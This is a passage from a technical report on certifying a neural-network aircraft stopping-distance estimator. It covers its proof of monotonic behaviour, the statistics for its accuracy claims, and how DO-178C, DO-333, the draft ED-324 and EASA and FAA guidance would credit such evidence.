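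- When μ is lower, the estimate is never shorter. (The software guarantees this.)
- When the runway is more slippery, the reported μ is never higher. (The engineers assume this.)
- Therefore, when the runway is more slippery, the estimate is never shorter.

The engineers cannot prove the assumption, because it depends on whoever measures the runway. Suppose rain lowers the true coefficient from 0.4 to 0.2 after the airport's last report. In the force model with a one-second braking delay, a 60-tonne aircraft touching down at 70 m/s now needs 1,203 m to stop. The software still estimates 664 m, and this does not violate R1.

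The argument should therefore include who is responsible for each assumption and how they would notice if it stopped being true. The airport might be responsible for the friction assumption, with a limit on how old a friction report may be, and the airline's loading department for the mass assumption.

### The argument for R5

R5 requires the network's estimate to be within 10% of the true distance in 95% of test landings. Testers can establish that by counting, but a certifier wants to know about future landings. Extending the result to them requires assuming that the test landings are a random sample of landings in service.

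A score of exactly 95% is then too low. A network that is really within the margin on only 94% of landings would score at least 95% in about one test of 1,000 landings in ten. To be 95% confident that the true share is at least 95%, the engineers need the number of errors k to satisfy

P(at most k errors, if the true error rate is 5%) ≤ 0.05

For 1,000 landings, the largest such k is 38.

That total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 landings are on runways with a coefficient near 0.1, where R4's floor makes the estimate about 16% too long. All 30 count as errors, but the software still passes with up to eight errors on the other 970. The engineers should therefore make a separate claim for each type of surface, which takes more data. Even if all 30 estimates were within the margin, the engineers could be 95% confident only that more than about 90% of all estimates on such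 runways would be. Raising that 90% to 95% takes at least 59 landings without an error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05.

These figures are valid only if the landings are independent and nobody used them to train or choose the network. Twenty landings at one airport on one wet evening share the same weather and friction report, so they provide much less evidence than twenty from different days. The engineers should also count short estimates separately from long ones, since only a short estimate can leave the crew without a warning.

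The arguments for R1 and R5 should be separate. R1 rests on a proof and R5 on the accuracy of estimates, so neither argument can make up for a weakness in the other. A combined claim that the software is "95% safe" would make both impossible to check.

### Where a reviewer would challenge the argument

A reviewer will probably want to know which hazard R1 prevents. R1 does not exclude the main hazard, which is an aircraft that cannot stop and a crew that gets no warning. Even a network whose weights were all zero would pass every check in the table. Engineers should claim only that R1 excludes one kind of fault, a reversed response to an unfamiliar combination of inputs, and that it lets them extend a finite set of checks to the landings in between.

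The requirement itself is open to question, because R1's rule for mass holds only while drag and reverse thrust together exceed μL. Suppose the thrust reversers and the spoilers (the panels that reduce lift after touchdown) both fail. If μ is 0.4 and lift is more than 2.5 times drag, this condition is not met, and a heavier aircraft stops slightly sooner than a lighter one at the same speed. The software receives no information about spoilers or reversers, so it cannot reject such landings. The engineers would need either test data for this case or an explicit limit on their claim.

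The software gives no estimate for some landings, such as a touchdown at 70 m/s on a runway with a coefficient of 0.05. The claim for R1 still holds, but a reviewer could fairly object that the guarantee covers these landings only because the software refuses to estimate them. Answering that objection requires the refusal rate on slippery runways and an account of what the crew does after a refusal.

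The structural check is itself a program. Under DO-178C, engineers must qualify a tool (show that it is dependable enough for its purpose) if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. With 1,281 weights, a person can read the list and confirm the result. For a much larger network, the engineers would have to qualify the checker, and their tests with deliberately added faults would be useful evidence.

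### Whether current documents give credit for structure

DO-178C has no rules for neural networks, but its ordinary rules cover the sort, the floor and the range checks. The weight file might fit what the standard calls a parameter data item, a separate file of values that changes how a program behaves. A reviewer can check such a file against the requirement "Every weight shall be zero or more", but not against "The weights shall estimate the stopping distance".

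DO-333, the standard's formal-methods supplement, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. In the slides *FM@Collins* (2019), Cofer, a researcher at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, answered "maybe" to the question of whether formal methods satisfy certification objectives, and expected them to eliminate some but not all testing. Because the supplement is not limited to any type of software, R1's proof could in principle earn certification credit without a new rule for machine learning. The engineers would have to justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, so the evidence about rounding is essential.

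The draft ED-324/ARP6983 is the closest thing to a dedicated standard. In their 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe controls on requirements, data, training and performance, but mention no separate credit for properties that hold for any weights. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists June 2027 for the standard's worked use cases, so the first applicants may have the standard some months before the examples are available.

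EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives more detail. EASA describes Issue 02 as short of definitive guidance, but lets applicants use it until formal rules exist. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it as requiring developers to quantify how well the network generalises beyond its training data, show that it tolerates small input changes, and explain its behaviour well enough for certifiers to justify it. They mention robustness guarantees as one kind of supporting theory and interpretable architectures as one way to explain a network. EASA and Collins Aerospace also studied proof methods for neural networks in *IPC Project ForMuLA*.

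R1's proof would help with both robustness and explanation. But Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary mentions no extra credit for a property that holds by construction over one that developers have only measured.

In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that nobody can separate a machine-learning model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. This is true of R5 but not of R1, which would hold even if the engineers had trained the network on random numbers. The paper does not discuss properties like R1, so an applicant should point out the exception to the regulator.

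The FAA's 2024 roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA prefers existing methods wherever they work, and certification will require developers to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. R1 to R4 meet the tracing condition more directly than any record of training could. The FAA settles new questions project by project in documents called issue papers, so an applicant would propose the structural argument in one of these.

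Outside aviation, ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469 discusses AI in safety functions of all kinds. It describes supervisory functions that keep an AI component's output within safe limits, similar to the fixed code for R2 and R4. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles and requires developers to present an assurance argument, where structural evidence fits naturally. Neither document assigns a fixed amount of credit to such evidence.

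| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Published in 2011 | Regulators accept them as a means of compliance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; the target date has moved from June to 31 December 2026 | None until publication and recognition by regulators |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 dates from March 2024; comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed in August 2026 | Guidance only |
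| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules from November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | None until adoption |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Strategy only |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft follow-up to TR 5469 | None while in draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Voluntary |

The European rules may take some time. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07. A second proposal will then apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current plan. This issue adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that operate without a person present.

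### The Collins Aerospace cruise-altitude network

One neural network, Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser, has already been through the FAA's process. It recommends an altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it, so the function is only DAL D. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, explains in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the company chose a modest function because it wanted to test the certification route. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

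Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom is Cofer, list what Collins submitted:

- an overview of the network's design and the conditions in which it would operate
- a description of the training data, how Collins collected it, and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's own criteria

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. None of the listed evidence relies on the network's structure. A line of code that keeps the advice below the aircraft's maximum altitude would be easy to write and trace, but neither account mentions one.

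The case therefore shows that a network can gain acceptance at DAL D on documentation and test results alone. It is a weak precedent for anything more critical, because the missing links from weights to requirements caused Collins little trouble at Level D but would matter at Levels A to C.

In the stopping-distance network, the engineers allowed no negative weights because of R1, so this design choice traces to a particular requirement. Cofer (2023) argues that traceability objectives are irrelevant to neural networks because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices of this kind. That reasoning fairly describes an ordinary network, but it doesn't account for the restriction on weights here.

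### Evidence about the process or about the product

Regulators and the standards committee disagree over what kind of evidence should carry the most weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on how developers build a network, when the agency would rather evaluate the network they install. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and specific evidence. The stopping-distance software could respond to them like this:

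| FAA characteristic | Evidence from the stopping-distance software |
|---|---|
| Precision: how closely outputs match the expected ones | Errors on test landings (R5) |
| Behaviour, inside and outside the intended conditions | Proofs of R1 to R4 for valid estimates; R6's refusal of inputs outside their ranges |
| Expected error in use | Statistics for each type of surface (R5) |
| Level of confidence | The calculation that allows 38 errors in 1,000 |
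| Sensitivity to changes in the inputs | R1 fixes the direction of the change; engineers have to measure its size |
| Completeness of the data | A count of landings for each combination of conditions |

Structure contributes to only two of the six rows, and only partly to each. For instance, R6 checks each input separately, so it would accept a combination of speed, mass and friction unlike any training example. The straight-line design would do better on sensitivity because it also limits the size of the change, apart from rounding.

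The committee argues that aviation has always controlled errors by controlling development. In its slides, it says that objectives matched to a failure's severity limit both mistakes and unintended behaviour, and that the new document fills a gap without disturbing the standards around it. As a precaution with an unfamiliar technology, the document covers only supervised learning, excludes learning in service, and goes no higher than DAL C. At a symposium reported by EUROCAE (2026), panellists from Airbus, Thales, Collins and EASA, among others, agreed that the draft allows for the data-driven nature of AI while keeping aviation's safety levels.

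The two sides are closer than this suggests. The committee calls its approach performance-based, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft requires developers to confirm that the trained network still performs as it should after it is installed in the real system. But the FAA's concern is reasonable, because two teams can follow the same process with the same data and produce networks that differ on some rare landing, and nobody could tell from their process records which one is wrong. Tests of the installed network are also limited, because they cover only the landings that somebody thought to include, while good development records at least show how the team searched for gaps.

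A structural guarantee is useful to both the committee and the FAA. For the committee, "no negative weights" is a design decision that the engineers made before training, with a recorded reason and a link to R1. An FAA inspector can confirm that the installed file contains no negative weights without knowing how the team trained the network.

Some in the industry would rather have regulators judge the whole system. The US trade group AIA wants them to evaluate AI by its role in a system instead of regulating the model. It also opposes holding AI to stricter requirements than conventional software at the same level of risk. According to Evans, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation says machine-learning modules need surrounding layers that detect faults and switch to a safe mode. Fixed code such as R4's floor and R6's refusals would suit this approach well.

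An alternative under study organises the argument around three properties of the finished product: intent (the requirements describe what people want), correctness (the product meets the requirements) and innocuity (anything in the product beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops such arguments for a hypothetical network that uses camera images to help steer an aircraft onto the runway's centre line after touchdown. The FAA sponsored this research but has not adopted it as policy.

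For the stopping-distance software, the proofs of R1 to R4 would support correctness, and the check on lift and drag would support intent. Innocuity is the hardest to show, because the engineers cannot say what most of the weights are for. They can only show that the final estimate satisfies R1 to R4 whatever the weights do.

### Why a guarantee does not justify a higher level

A DAL depends on the consequences of a failure, so better evidence cannot change it. If the safety assessment puts the stopping-distance function at DAL B, a proof of R1 helps the developers meet some of that level's requirements, but they still have to meet the rest. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning in items at DAL A or B, and that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. Neither restriction has an exception for networks with proven properties.

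The guarantees let the safety assessors limit how far the estimate can fall short. The 60-tonne aircraft in the earlier example, landing at 70 m/s with μ at 0.4, needs 664 m to stop. If the network fails completely and returns zero, the software returns R4's floor of 624 m. The estimate for this landing can therefore be at most 40 m too short, provided that the inputs are correct and the brakes work as the model assumes. With 640 m of runway left, the aircraft would overrun by 24 m without a warning, even though the software had satisfied R1 to R4. The assessors still have to decide how serious a 40 m error is.

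EASA does not allow a lower level simply because the network is one part of a larger system, and Collins did not receive one from the FAA. To argue for a lower level on the grounds that the fixed code would catch the network's worst errors, an applicant would have to show that this code alone keeps the aircraft safe when the network is wrong. The 24 m overrun shows that it does not do so here. Any argument for using this software in a more critical role would therefore have to rely on R5, which allows one test landing in 20 to be more than 10% wrong.
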